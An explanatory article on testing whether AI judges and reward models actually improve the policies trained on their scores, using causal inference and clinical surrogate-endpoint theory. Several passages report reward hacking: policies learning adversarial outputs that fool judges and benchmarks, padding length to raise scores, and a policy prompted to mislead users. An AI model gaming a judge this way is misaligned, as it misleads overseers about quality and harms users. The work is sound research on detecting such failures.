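# Interventional and observational evidence that an AI judge improves the models it scores

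## What it means to validate a judge by its results

An AI judge is a language model that scores or ranks the outputs of another model. It may be a general chatbot with a grading prompt or a reward model, which developers fine-tune to output a single number. Developers use judges where no program can check an answer, as in medical advice or long explanations of science, and they use the scores to compare models, filter outputs and train models. The common way to test a judge is to compare its verdicts with reference labels on a fixed set of outputs. The share that agrees is the judge's static accuracy. Another way is to examine what happened after someone put the judge to use.

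A team building a model to answer medical questions might use RaR-Medicine, a set of about 20,000 prompts that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) released with *Rubrics as Rewards*. One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis should get in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer is about 150 mEq because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The team's model writes a different free-text reply each time, and nobody has labelled them right or wrong. So the team gives the judge a rubric, a checklist with a weight for each item, and the judge marks each item true or false.

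*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines such verdicts into one score by adding the weights of the items marked true and dividing by the sum of the positive weights, which is 22 for this question. Suppose one reply states the formula, cites the patient's values, says that such a large deficit calls for care, and then recommends the whole 780 mEq with no warning. It earns 5 + 3 + 2, loses 1 for the missing warning, and scores 9/22, or 0.41. Another reply recommends 150 mEq and explains why a full correction would overshoot, but shows no arithmetic. It earns 5 + 4 and also scores 0.41. The dangerous reply and the safe one get the same score even though the judge marked every item correctly.

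The team could make two claims for its judge. The first is that answers with high scores did better later, for example when clinicians read them. Records of scores and outcomes are enough to support this claim. The second is that training with the judge made a model better. To support that, the team has to know what would have happened without the judge.

The policy is the model whose outputs the judge scores. The downstream outcome is the result that matters after the team has used the judge, and the outcome evaluator is whatever measures that result: a program, people, or a second model. Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave no training rewards and served as the outcome evaluator, but it was also one of three models that supplied the reference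 labels for measuring the judges' static accuracy. One of their tests was HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language-model pipeline generated most of the conversations, so even this downstream outcome is only an indirect measure of how a model would serve real patients.

Zhang and colleagues found that a judge's static accuracy does not always predict how well it trains policies, so testing those policies can be worth the computing time. When GPT-OSS-20B rated each rubric item from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, its measured accuracy fell in all four settings, but the policies it trained did better in seven of eight comparisons. The fall in accuracy deserves some caution because the two formulas differ slightly (distance from a mean score for ratings, agreement with a majority vote for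 true/false), whereas the training results all use one scale.

### From a score to a changed policy

The simplest way to use a judge is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n answers to a question, the judge scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy does not change.

In reinforcement learning the scores change the policy. The policy writes answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Much of the work on rubric judges uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect on a prompt. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. With scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for a group of G answers, answer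 i gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Zhang and colleagues sample eight answers per question. In their example, the judge scores six answers 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0, for a mean of 0.675 and a standard deviation of 0.263.

| Answers | Judge's score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six answers | 0.8 | +0.125 | +0.47 |
| One answer | 0.6 | −0.075 | −0.28 |
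| One answer | 0 | −0.675 | −2.56 |

Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the six leading answers, slightly lowers it for those in the 0.6 answer, and strongly lowers it for those in the answer that scored 0. GRPO limits the size of the step in two ways. It clips the ratio of new to old probability, so an answer adds no further gain once its probability has moved far enough, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Implementations differ in small ways. *OR Else* (2026) notes that a small constant prevents division by zero when all scores are equal, and that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. For instance, dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the variance gives advantages of +0.44, −0.27 and −2.40 here.

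If the judge adds 0.1 to all eight scores, no advantage changes, so a uniformly lenient judge does no harm. But a single changed score can redirect the whole step. Suppose another judge agrees on seven of the answers but gives the worst one 0.8 as well. The mean rises to 0.775, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.066, and the advantage of the 0.6 answer drops from −0.28 to −2.65, even though its own score is the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, in general, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the answers hardly differ. Some researchers therefore leave out the division, but the policy then learns less from hard questions that it almost always gets wrong.

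If all eight scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. In one of Zhang and colleagues' medical settings, GPT-OSS-20B gave uniform scores to 38.8% of groups when it returned bare verdicts and to 6.2% when it wrote a critique first. The resulting policies scored about the same on HealthBench (0.262 and 0.261), despite the difference in ties. This shows how hard it is to predict a training result from the properties of the reward, but it is weak evidence that ties are harmless, because the tie counts come from a single seed and the first 80 training steps.

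### The effect, and the comparison inside it

The claim that a judge improves models can be written as a quantity. Let $Y(j)$ be the downstream outcome of the policy that emerges from training with judge j. The effect of j, against a comparison j′, is

$$\Delta(j, j') = \mathbb{E}[Y(j)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(j')]$$

The expectation averages over the test prompts and over randomness in training, such as which answers the policy sampled. Both sides of the comparison use the same starting weights, training prompts, number of steps and outcome evaluator. "Judge" here means the whole scoring procedure, including the prompt and the rubric, because changing any part of it changes the reward.

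This is the standard definition from causal inference. It is difficult to apply in medicine because a patient takes one treatment at a time, so nobody sees the other outcome. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* frames the question as whether the same individual's disease would have persisted under the comparison treatment. The definition is easier to apply in machine learning because a team can copy the starting weights and train one copy with each judge. However, the team cannot determine the expectation from one run per judge, because a second run with the same judge would give a somewhat different result.

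The comparison j′ is part of the claim, because an effect is defined only relative to an alternative. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* gives the example of smoking a pack of cigarettes a day, which can cause lung cancer relative to not smoking and can prevent it relative to smoking two packs.

The measured benefit of a judge can depend heavily on the alternative it is compared with, as Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiments show. They started from Qwen2.5-7B and tested on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts. A policy trained with a rubric-guided judge scored 35.9%. That was 12.0 points higher than a policy trained with a judge that gave an overall mark from 1 to 10 (23.9%), 4.2 points higher than one trained with the same overall-mark judge plus a reference answer (31.7%), and 15.5 points higher than one fine-tuned on expert answers without a judge (20.4%).

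The largest of these gains is the least informative about judges because it compares two training methods. The 12.0-point gain combines the effect of the rubric with that of extra information, since a stronger model wrote the rubrics with the reference answers in view and the plain 1-to-10 judge never had that information. The 4.2-point gain comes closer to measuring the value of the checklist itself. When the rubric writer could not see reference answers, the policy reached 32.0%, 0.3 points above the result for the 1-to-10 judge with a reference. The paper describes even its weakest rubric variant as significantly better than that judge, but a 0.3-point difference is too small to support that claim when the table gives only one score per method and no spread across runs.

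Any gain over the untrained model, the easiest baseline to use, includes whatever the policy would have learned from further training under almost any reward. Training with a random reward is one way to measure that part, because it keeps the training but removes the judge's information. How useful a judge appears also depends on which policy is tested. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GPT-OSS-20B as a true/false judge, the HealthBench score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 0.140 to 0.158, with a standard deviation of 0.014 across the runs with the larger judge. The same replacement moved Qwen3-1.7B's score only from 0.260 to 0.261.

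### Why a correlation is a different quantity

A judge's scores can correlate with outcomes across existing answers even when the judge is useless for improving the policy. Suppose half the questions in a medical log are easy and half are hard. The judge gives 0.8 to every answer to an easy question and 0.4 to every answer to a hard one. Clinicians later approve 90% of the answers to easy questions and 50% of the answers to hard ones. Across the log, score and approval correlate at about 0.44, which many teams would welcome. But the judge gives all answers to the same question the same score, so best-of-n picks at random and every GRPO advantage is zero.

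Difficulty is a confounder here. In epidemiology, *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele* (Ikram, 2019) defines a confounder in simple terms as a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. For judges, the exposure may be an answer's score, as in the log, or the choice of judge. If well-funded teams buy better judges and also start from better models, their policies will do better even if the judges contributed nothing.

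A pooled correlation can also make a good judge look bad. A judge may rank the answers to each question correctly but score hard questions too generously and easy ones too harshly. Its pooled correlation with approval could then be close to zero, or negative, but it would still be a good judge to train with, because GRPO first subtracts each question's average score. Comparing answers within a question fixes the problem in both examples, but it doesn't show what happens when training pushes the policy towards answers that were rare or absent in the log. Surrogate endpoints in medicine have a similar limitation.

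### Editing the text, selecting with the judge, training with the judge

Researchers use the word "intervention" for three kinds of experiment on judges, and only two of them bear on downstream effect.

One kind edits the text that the judge reads and records how the score moves. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, have a language model rewrite answers to change one attribute, such as sentiment, and estimate

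$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$$

where X is the prompt, Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of an answer with and without the attribute, and R is the reward model's score. The form is almost the same as that of Δ above, and the estimate is properly causal. But the outcome in this formula is the score itself. It measures how sensitive the judge is to sentiment, and no policy appears in it anywhere.

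Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, repair panels of judges by changing the formatting, length or order of candidates while trying to keep the quality of the answer the same, then giving less weight to scoring patterns that change with these edits. They also prove, for a simple model of a panel, that recorded scores alone, however many there are, cannot show whether the judges agree because of quality or because of a shared bias. Their method improved static accuracy, cutting the error against reference labels by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges.

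*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests judges of scientific claims with two kinds of edits. Some, such as a change of register, should leave the verdict alone. Others, such as deleting a hedge so that the claim goes beyond its evidence, should change it, and human annotators decided which edits belonged in this second group. Across seven judges, the verdict held in 94.5% of the cases where it should have held, but changed in only 31.9% of those where it should have changed. A policy trained with such a judge would plausibly gain little from keeping its hedges and might learn to drop them, but somebody would have to train one to test this.

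Using the judge to select one of n answers tests a downstream effect. The natural measure of that effect is the outcome of the judge's pick minus the outcome of a random pick from the same n answers. Since selection leaves the policy unchanged, the selected answer can't be better than the best of the n.

Training lifts that ceiling, but it also gives the policy thousands of steps to find whatever the judge overrates. In a controlled study, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with judges that reason before scoring did well under a separate "gold-standard" judge, while policies trained with non-reasoning judges did not. The successful policies did well by learning to write adversarial outputs, which also scored highly on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark judged by a model. The change of judge caused the higher scores, but those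 scores don't establish that the answers were better, because the same adversarial outputs could fool the outcome evaluator.

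## Correlating judge scores with later outcomes

A team that has used a judge for a while usually already has the data for an observational study, since it has logged scored answers and kept some record of what happened next. It can compare scores with outcomes at three levels. Across responses, each data point is one answer, with its score and an outcome such as whether the user accepted it. Across models, each point is one model, with its average score and the share of tasks it solved. Across deployed versions, each point is one release of the same product, and the team checks whether releases with higher scores also had more satisfied users. The team doesn't change the judge in any of these comparisons, so something other than the judge may explain a correlation, and the most likely explanation depends on the level.

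### Difficulty, capability and time

When scores are correlated with outcomes across responses, the most likely confounder is the prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much the prompt contributed to one such correlation. GPT-5, as the judge, scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The scores correlated at 0.47 with quality labels that came with the data. Subtracting each prompt's average from both lowered the correlation to 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% in the labels.

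These figures are enough to split the pooled correlation into two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}$$

With $r_{\text{within}}$ at 0.27, the last term is about 0.06, so only that much of the 0.47 reflects an ability to tell apart answers to the same prompt. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts get good answers, which doesn't help with best-of-n selection or GRPO. The exact split may not carry over to other products, because the labels were ready-made quality scores rather than users' later reactions.

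Differences in capability between models affect both their judge scores and their later outcomes. Weak models misspell more words and also solve fewer tasks, so the average scores from a judge that only counts spelling mistakes could track success almost perfectly across models ranging from very small to very large. A policy trained with this judge would only learn to spell better. Averaging makes the correlation look stronger, because the judge's errors on single answers cancel out over thousands of them. A judge could therefore show a correlation of 0.95 across ten models and still hardly be able to rank two answers to the same question.

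Judge scores are hard to compare with outcomes across deployed versions because much else changes between releases. A team may switch to a better base model, rewrite the system prompt and redesign the interface, while users who disliked the old version leave. If the judge's vendor updates its underlying model, a score of 0.8 may also stand for different quality in March and in September. A product with six releases provides only six data points, and any two quantities that both rise over time will correlate across them.

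Logs from a deployed product have another weakness if the team used the judge to decide what to release, because the low-scoring answers are missing. Suppose score and outcome correlate at 0.6 across everything the policy writes, and both follow a bell curve. Among the tenth of answers with the highest scores, the correlation is only about 0.29, although the judge is no worse. The bias can be larger if people overrule the judge. When reviewers release a low-scoring answer because they noticed something good about it, the low-scoring answers in the log are unusually good, and the correlation may vanish or turn negative. A team could reject a useful judge because of this evidence. Releasing a small random sample of answers regardless of score would avoid the problem, but users would see some bad ones.

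Length and style are harder to deal with because they belong to the answer itself, and training can change them.

### A judge that also rewards length

Let each answer have a quality Q with variance 4 and a length L with variance 1, both measured from their averages and independent of each other. The judge's score is $S = Q + L$. The outcome is $Y = Q - 0.5L$, because users want good answers and lose patience with long ones. Then

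$$\text{Cov}(S, Y) = 4 - 0.5 = 3.5, \quad \text{Var}(S) = 5, \quad \text{Var}(Y) = 4.25$$

and the correlation is $3.5/\sqrt{5 \times 4.25}$, or about 0.76. Few judges do that well on real data. The regression slope is 3.5/5 = 0.7, so the log suggests that 2 more points of score bring 1.4 more points of outcome.

That forecast is right when someone picks higher-scoring answers from the existing pool. If an answer scores 2 points above average, then on average 1.6 of those points come from quality and 0.4 from length, which gives an outcome of 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. But training can raise the score through a different mix of quality and length.

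| What training adds | Change in score | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to quality | +2 | +2 |
| 0.5 to quality, 1.5 to length | +2 | −0.25 |
| 2 to length | +2 | −1 |

The judge rewards all three policies equally. Users are worse off once more than two-thirds of the gain in score comes from length, and a policy may well end up there, because it can lengthen its answers more easily than it can increase its knowledge. Logging a million answers would give the team a very precise estimate of the correlation, but it would not show which of the three policies in the table they were about to get.

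### Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

Clinical researchers have long studied the same problem. When the outcome they care about takes years to appear, they measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage instead of survival. With an AI judge, the change of policy is the treatment, the judge's score is the surrogate, and the downstream outcome is the true endpoint.

The standard warning about surrogates comes from a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat. People with these arrhythmias die of heart problems more often, so researchers used arrhythmias as a surrogate for cardiac death. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, the drug was approved because it reduced arrhythmias, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude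 the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, repeat an estimate of more than 50,000 deaths for one such drug.

*Criteria for surrogate end points* introduced the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. It also showed that the paradox can occur with surrogates that meet the main criteria statisticians had proposed.

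The oldest of these criteria comes from Ross Prentice. Molenberghs (2023), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, quotes his definition of 1989, by which a test for an effect on the surrogate should be equivalent to a test for an effect on the true endpoint. In practice, researchers check that the treatment affects the surrogate, that the surrogate predicts the outcome, and that the outcome no longer depends on the treatment once the surrogate is known:

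$$Y \perp T \mid S$$

For a judge, this last condition means that answers with the same score must do equally well whether they come from the trained or the untrained policy. The judge that rewards length fails this test. If Q and L are normally distributed, answers with a score of 2 have an average outcome of 1.4 before training, but −1 after training has added 2 to length. The team could therefore use the criterion to detect the problem only after training the policy and measuring its outcomes, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

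Even a surrogate that meets Prentice's condition can improve while the outcome gets worse. Suppose clinicians approve 80% of answers with a score of 0.6, 82% of answers with a score of 0.8 and no answers with a score of 0, and that these rates are the same before and after training. The old policy scores 0.6 on every answer. The new policy scores 0.8 on nine answers out of ten and 0 on the tenth. The average score rises from 0.60 to 0.72, but approval falls from 80% to about 74% because clinicians reject every answer that scores 0.

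Prentice's condition can also mislead when another factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that comparing patients with the same surrogate value is different from setting the surrogate to that value by experiment. Patients who reach a given value with the drug may differ in general health from patients who reach it without it. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, considers Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

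Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a causal alternative in 2002, the principal surrogate. They grouped patients by the two surrogate values each would have with and without the treatment. Causal necessity requires that the treatment have no effect on the outcome when those values are equal. Peter Gilbert and Michael Hudgens later added causal sufficiency, which requires some effect on the outcome wherever the treatment changes the surrogate. *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials* (Jiang, Ding and Geng, 2015) states both conditions in terms of the average effect on the outcome, which must be zero in groups where the surrogate stays the same and nonzero in groups where it changes.

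A nonzero effect can be positive or negative, so a judge can pass both tests while every outcome gets worse. In the example where training adds 2 to the length of every answer, no answer can violate causal necessity because every score changes, and causal sufficiency holds because every outcome changes too, though for the worse. Both surrogate values are easier to find for judges than for drugs, because a team can give the same prompt to both policies, ideally several times, and score all the answers.

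Steffen Lauritzen's stricter criterion, the strong surrogate, requires that the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate. A judge's score almost never meets this requirement, because a patient who reads a medical answer, for example, is helped or harmed by the text and never sees the score. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, therefore treat the score and the outcome as parallel measurements of the same answer. Anything in the text that the judge misses or overrates can affect the user in ways the score doesn't capture.

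A strong surrogate can still give the wrong sign for a treatment's effect on the outcome. Yin and colleagues reproduce a numerical example, based on arrhythmia drugs, in which researchers cannot distinguish between two types of patient.

| | Type A (30% of patients) | Type B (70% of patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia under control without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Arrhythmia under control with the drug | 79% | 99% |
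| Survival if under control | 98% | 99% |
| Survival if not under control | 0% | 98% |

Across all patients, the drug raises the share with a controlled arrhythmia by 62 percentage points, and controlling the arrhythmia raises survival by 30 points. But the drug lowers survival by 4.9 points, from 97.4% to 92.5%. This happens because nearly all the patients it helps control their arrhythmia are type B, who hardly need that control, while it makes control less likely for type A patients, who depend on it to survive. Similarly, training would raise the average judge score but worsen outcomes if it raised scores on questions the policy already answered well enough and lowered them on the few where a mistake is dangerous.

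*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) describes conditions from Wu and colleagues that rule out the paradox. The average outcome must rise with the surrogate in at least one arm of the trial, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones at every value of the surrogate. If the treatment also shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, and not only its mean, the average outcome cannot fall. The drug example breaks the requirement about treated patients, because about 97% of patients whose arrhythmia persists survive without the drug and only about 10% survive with it. But checking this requirement also takes outcome data from the treated arm.

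Yin and colleagues found a condition that can be checked without those data. For a strong surrogate with two possible values, they compute a threshold from the outcomes in the control arm and the surrogate readings in the treated arm. If the causal effect of the surrogate on the outcome exceeds the threshold, the treatment must help on average. In the drug example, the effect is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.37, so the condition correctly gives no guarantee. The condition is of little use for judges, because a score that nobody acts on has no causal effect on the outcome.

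A correct sign on average may not be enough either. Ma and colleagues construct a case that meets Prentice's condition. In it, the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate and a better surrogate harms nobody. The treatment improves the average outcome by 3 percentage points but harms 23.5% of individuals. A policy with better average results could likewise have become worse on almost a quarter of its questions.

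For everyday use, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele turned the problem into three questions, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists. They carry over to judges fairly directly:

- Might the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Extra length does this in the example above.
- Might confounding explain the association between surrogate and outcome? Prompt difficulty explains most of it in Landesberg's data.
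- Might the treatment improve the surrogate for different people than those whose outcome depends on it? For a policy, the equivalent is a higher score on questions where little was at stake.

Answering "probably not" to all three questions takes judgment, and a team that has just paid for a training run may not be impartial.

A more reliable method in medicine is to run randomized trials that record both the surrogate and the outcome, then check whether the treatment's effects on the two agree. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* explains that observational records cannot replace these trials because baseline health can influence the choice of treatment, the surrogate and the outcome. Jiang and colleagues analyzed ten trials of colon cancer treatment and concluded that three-year disease-free survival is a valid surrogate for five-year overall survival.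 Their analysis assumes that patients of the same type respond alike in every trial. The equivalent for an AI judge would be a set of training experiments that each report the gain in judge score and the gain in outcome.

### Getting more from the same log

Analysts can remove much of the confounding without an experiment. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes the effect of prompt difficulty, but it doesn't remove differences between the models that wrote the answers. Landesberg's four answers came from Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, one of them with an altered system prompt, so part of the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 may come from the judge responding to the stronger model's style. Drawing all the answers from a single model would settle this, but Landesberg's test of that kind covered only 24 prompts.

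Adjustment deals with factors that the team has measured. In the example with Q and L, a regression on both score and length recovers the exact relation

$$Y = S - 1.5L$$

If training adds 2 to length, the score also rises by 2, and the formula correctly predicts a change of 2 − 3 = −1. A team that logged the length of its answers, which takes almost no effort, would have predicted this drop.

Adjustment is harder with real data. There is no agreed way to count flattery or false confidence, and the analyst can adjust only for what was measured. Length may also be part of quality, since a complete answer about a drug interaction needs more room than a careless one. Adjusting for length would then remove some of the real difference in quality. The formula also works in the example because the relation stays linear however long the answers become. Training that adds 2 to length raises the average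 length by two standard deviations, and a real log would contain few answers that long from which to estimate the relation.

To calibrate a judge, a team measures the true outcome for a small sample of answers, learns what outcome each score corresponds to, and uses this to estimate outcomes for the many answers that have only a score.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan developed the most thorough version of this idea, Causal Judge Evaluation (CJE), and tested it on Chatbot Arena prompts. They began with 5,000 and kept 4,961 after dropping those with missing or unreliable data. Five policies answered every prompt:

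- a base policy, Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt
- a clone with the same model and system prompt but a different seed
- a "premium" policy, the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- the 70B model with an altered system prompt
- an "unhelpful" policy, the 70B model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user

The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model that scored each answer from 0 to 100. The outcome evaluator was GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per answer. It used the same grading prompt as the judge, so the "outcome" is a better model's opinion and may share some of the judge's errors. Landesberg and Narayan say that in production, human raters or business results would normally replace GPT-5.

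CJE uses outcome labels for a small sample of the base policy's answers to learn a function $f(S, L)$ that predicts the outcome from the judge's score $S$ and the answer's length $L$. A flexible regression first combines score and length into a single index. A second regression then maps the index to outcomes, with the constraint that the prediction never falls as the index rises. The second regression also keeps the average prediction equal to the average label.

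Each policy π then writes new answers to the same n prompts, the judge scores them, and the estimated value of the policy is the average prediction:

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(S_i, L_i)$$

CJE adds the predictions' average error on labelled answers as a correction. To compute confidence intervals, it resamples the prompts 2,000 times and refits f each time, so the intervals include the uncertainty from having few labels.

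All of this depends on the base policy's calibration being right for the other policies as well. Prentice's condition would guarantee that, but CJE needs only a weaker one, that the errors average out to zero for the policy in question:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Y - f(S, L)] = 0$$

The team can test this by labelling some of the new policy's answers. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 per policy. If the average error clearly differs from zero, the team should recalibrate with labels from that policy or not report its value. CJE differs from simply trusting a correlation because it includes this audit. For the policy that had learned to write longer answers, a calibration on scores alone would predict an outcome of 1.4, but the audited outcomes would average −1, an average error of −2.4.

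#### What the test found

Using all the prompts, with outcome labels for 5% of them, CJE put 98.7% of policy pairs in the right order, averaged over 50 seeds. This cost $4.05, excluding audits, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 grade everything. Across all combinations of sample size and label share, CJE averaged 94.4% of pairs in the right order, which Landesberg and Narayan call the more representative number.

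Uncalibrated judge scores ordered 90.9% of pairs correctly. Calibrating on the score alone raised this to 91.8%, and calibrating on both score and length raised it to 94.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting for length, a known confounder.

The ranking task was also fairly easy. Of the ten pairs among the five policies, four compare the unhelpful policy with a normal one, and one compares the base policy with its own clone, where any difference is due to chance. The other five pairs contain only three distinct comparisons, because the base policy and the clone are interchangeable. The result is good evidence that CJE can rank a handful of quite different systems, but weaker evidence that it could distinguish two checkpoints from similar training runs.

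Calibration made a much bigger difference to the estimated values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error fell from 0.083 to between 0.022 and 0.026. The usual 95% confidence intervals around the raw averages never contained the true value, because they account for random noise but not for a judge that consistently scores too high or too low. With calibration and resampling, about 95% of the intervals contained it. These figures exclude the unhelpful policy.

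The clone, the premium policy and the policy with the altered prompt passed the audit. The unhelpful policy failed with an average error of −0.31, so the calibrated judge rated its misleading answers far too highly. Landesberg and Narayan say that it still belonged at the bottom of the ranking, because its corrected value of about 0.48 is well below the others' values of about 0.75. The word "corrected" is probably a mistake, because if 0.48 were the value after subtracting 0.31, the original estimate would have been 0.79, the highest of the five, and CJE could have ordered at most 60% of the pairs correctly.

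CJE was calibrated on the base policy's answers, which were meant to be helpful. The relationship it learned between scores and outcomes didn't hold for the unhelpful policy, whose answers to the same prompts had a different aim. Training on a judge's scores also changes which answers earn high scores, so a calibration done before training is least reliable for the trained policy, which is the one the team most wants to evaluate.

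#### Harder outcomes and old logs

Landesberg and Narayan repeated the test with programming problems, where the outcome was whether the code passed its unit tests, so they did not have to rely on GPT-5 as the source of truth. GPT-4o-mini judged the policies' answers to 257 problems. Calibration reduced the error by 18% with 49 labels, by 32% with 97 labels, and by 84% with labels for all 974 samples.

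Two of the four target policies failed the audit. One wrote deliberately buggy code, and 31% of its samples scored below the base policy's tenth percentile, where CJE had few labelled examples to learn from. The other was GPT-4o-mini, the same model as the judge, with an average error of −0.065. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this error to the judge's preference for its own work, and they advise against letting a model judge itself without an audit. The error reductions cover only the two policies that passed. Those solved 87.2% and 87.4% of the problems, against 87.4% for the base policy, so CJE's good results on code come only from policies that performed almost the same as the base policy.

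They also tried to evaluate new policies using only answers logged from an old one. The standard method gives more weight to logged answers that the new policy would have been likely to write. It ordered 38% of pairs correctly, and 47% after the weights were stabilized, while guessing would give 50%. One reason is that the software interfaces returned unreliable probabilities. A more basic reason is that two models rarely write the same long text, so one policy's log contains little information about a policy that writes differently, even after reweighting. Excluding the clone, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers were typical of what each new policy would write.

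CJE is also sensitive to which answers receive labels. In a separate experiment on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers, the first answer was better in about 51% of the test pairs. CJE's estimates were 0.14 too low when the first answer was better in 30% of the labelled pairs, and 0.14 too high when it was better in 70%. An older method that corrects for the judge's error rates stayed nearly unbiased in both cases, although its estimates were less precise when labelled and test pairs matched. A team that draws its labels from released answers, or from last year's users, could have the same bias.

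#### The value of a policy and the effect of a judge

The five policies in the main test differed in size, system prompt and seed, and GPT-4.1-nano was not used to make any of them. Its scores could reliably identify the best of the five and still make a poor training reward, like the scores of the judge that counts spelling mistakes. CJE estimates $V(\pi)$ for policies that already exist. The effect of a judge is a difference between policies, which the team has to create by training with different judges. CJE can reduce the cost of measuring each policy's value, provided the team labels some answers from every policy and all of them pass the audit. If the team trains only one policy, CJE may correctly show that it is better than the old one, but it can't show how much of the gain the judge caused without a policy trained with a different judge for comparison.

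## Predicting training results from a judge's benchmark score

Since 2024, several research groups have trained the same policy with many different judges to check whether judges with higher accuracy on a fixed benchmark produce better policies. If they reliably did, developers could save a lot of money by comparing judges on a benchmark instead of training a policy with each one. Scoring an 8-billion-parameter judge on a benchmark takes about eight minutes, according to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), while measuring the quality of the policy it produces takes a full training run.

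The design is part experiment and part observation. Each training run is an intervention, because the researchers change only the judge, but they usually don't assign the judge's accuracy. Judges also differ in their base model, training data and spread of scores, and any of these could have made the trained policy better. Zhang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing two ways of scoring with the same model, but the judges on a leaderboard tend to differ in all three ways.

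Let $a_j$ be the accuracy of judge j and $z_j$ some other property, such as how closely the judge is related to the policy. Suppose the policy's result is

$$Y_j = \alpha + \beta a_j + \gamma z_j + \varepsilon_j$$

A regression of the results on accuracy alone does not estimate β. It estimates

$$\beta + \gamma\,\frac{\text{Cov}(a, z)}{\text{Var}(a)}$$

If accurate judges tend to be badly matched to the policy, the slope of training results on benchmark score can be negative even though accuracy helps. Adding more judges of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias from this mismatch.

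A correlation computed from only a few judges is also imprecise. With nine judges, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95.

### Two experiments from 2024

That 0.77 comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which released a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and tested its predictions with real users. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the policy, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models acted as judges and scored them all. For each judge, the researchers paired the answer it scored highest with one from a random rank, using the same ranks for every judge. They then trained the policy on each judge's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one and needs no new answers during training. Over six days in September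 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting models without knowing which was which and cast 12,190 votes.

The nine policies received Arena scores between 1172 and 1216, against 1178 for the untrained policy. Four of them scored below the untrained policy, though within the margin of error. The judge's size predicted these scores poorly. The lowest-scoring policy was trained with a 340-billion-parameter judge, and the policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 31 points higher than the one trained with a 20-billion-parameter judge from the same family.

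The judge's accuracy on single pairs of answers that people had compared best predicted these scores. How well a judge ranked 20 whole models had almost no correlation with the results, which fits the earlier point that averages hide a judge's errors on individual answers. Scores on RewardBench, the main benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the results. But Frick and colleagues had picked judges that did well on RewardBench, and selecting judges by a score weakens that score's correlation with anything else. The negative correlation is therefore poor evidence that RewardBench misleads people choosing from a wider range of judges.

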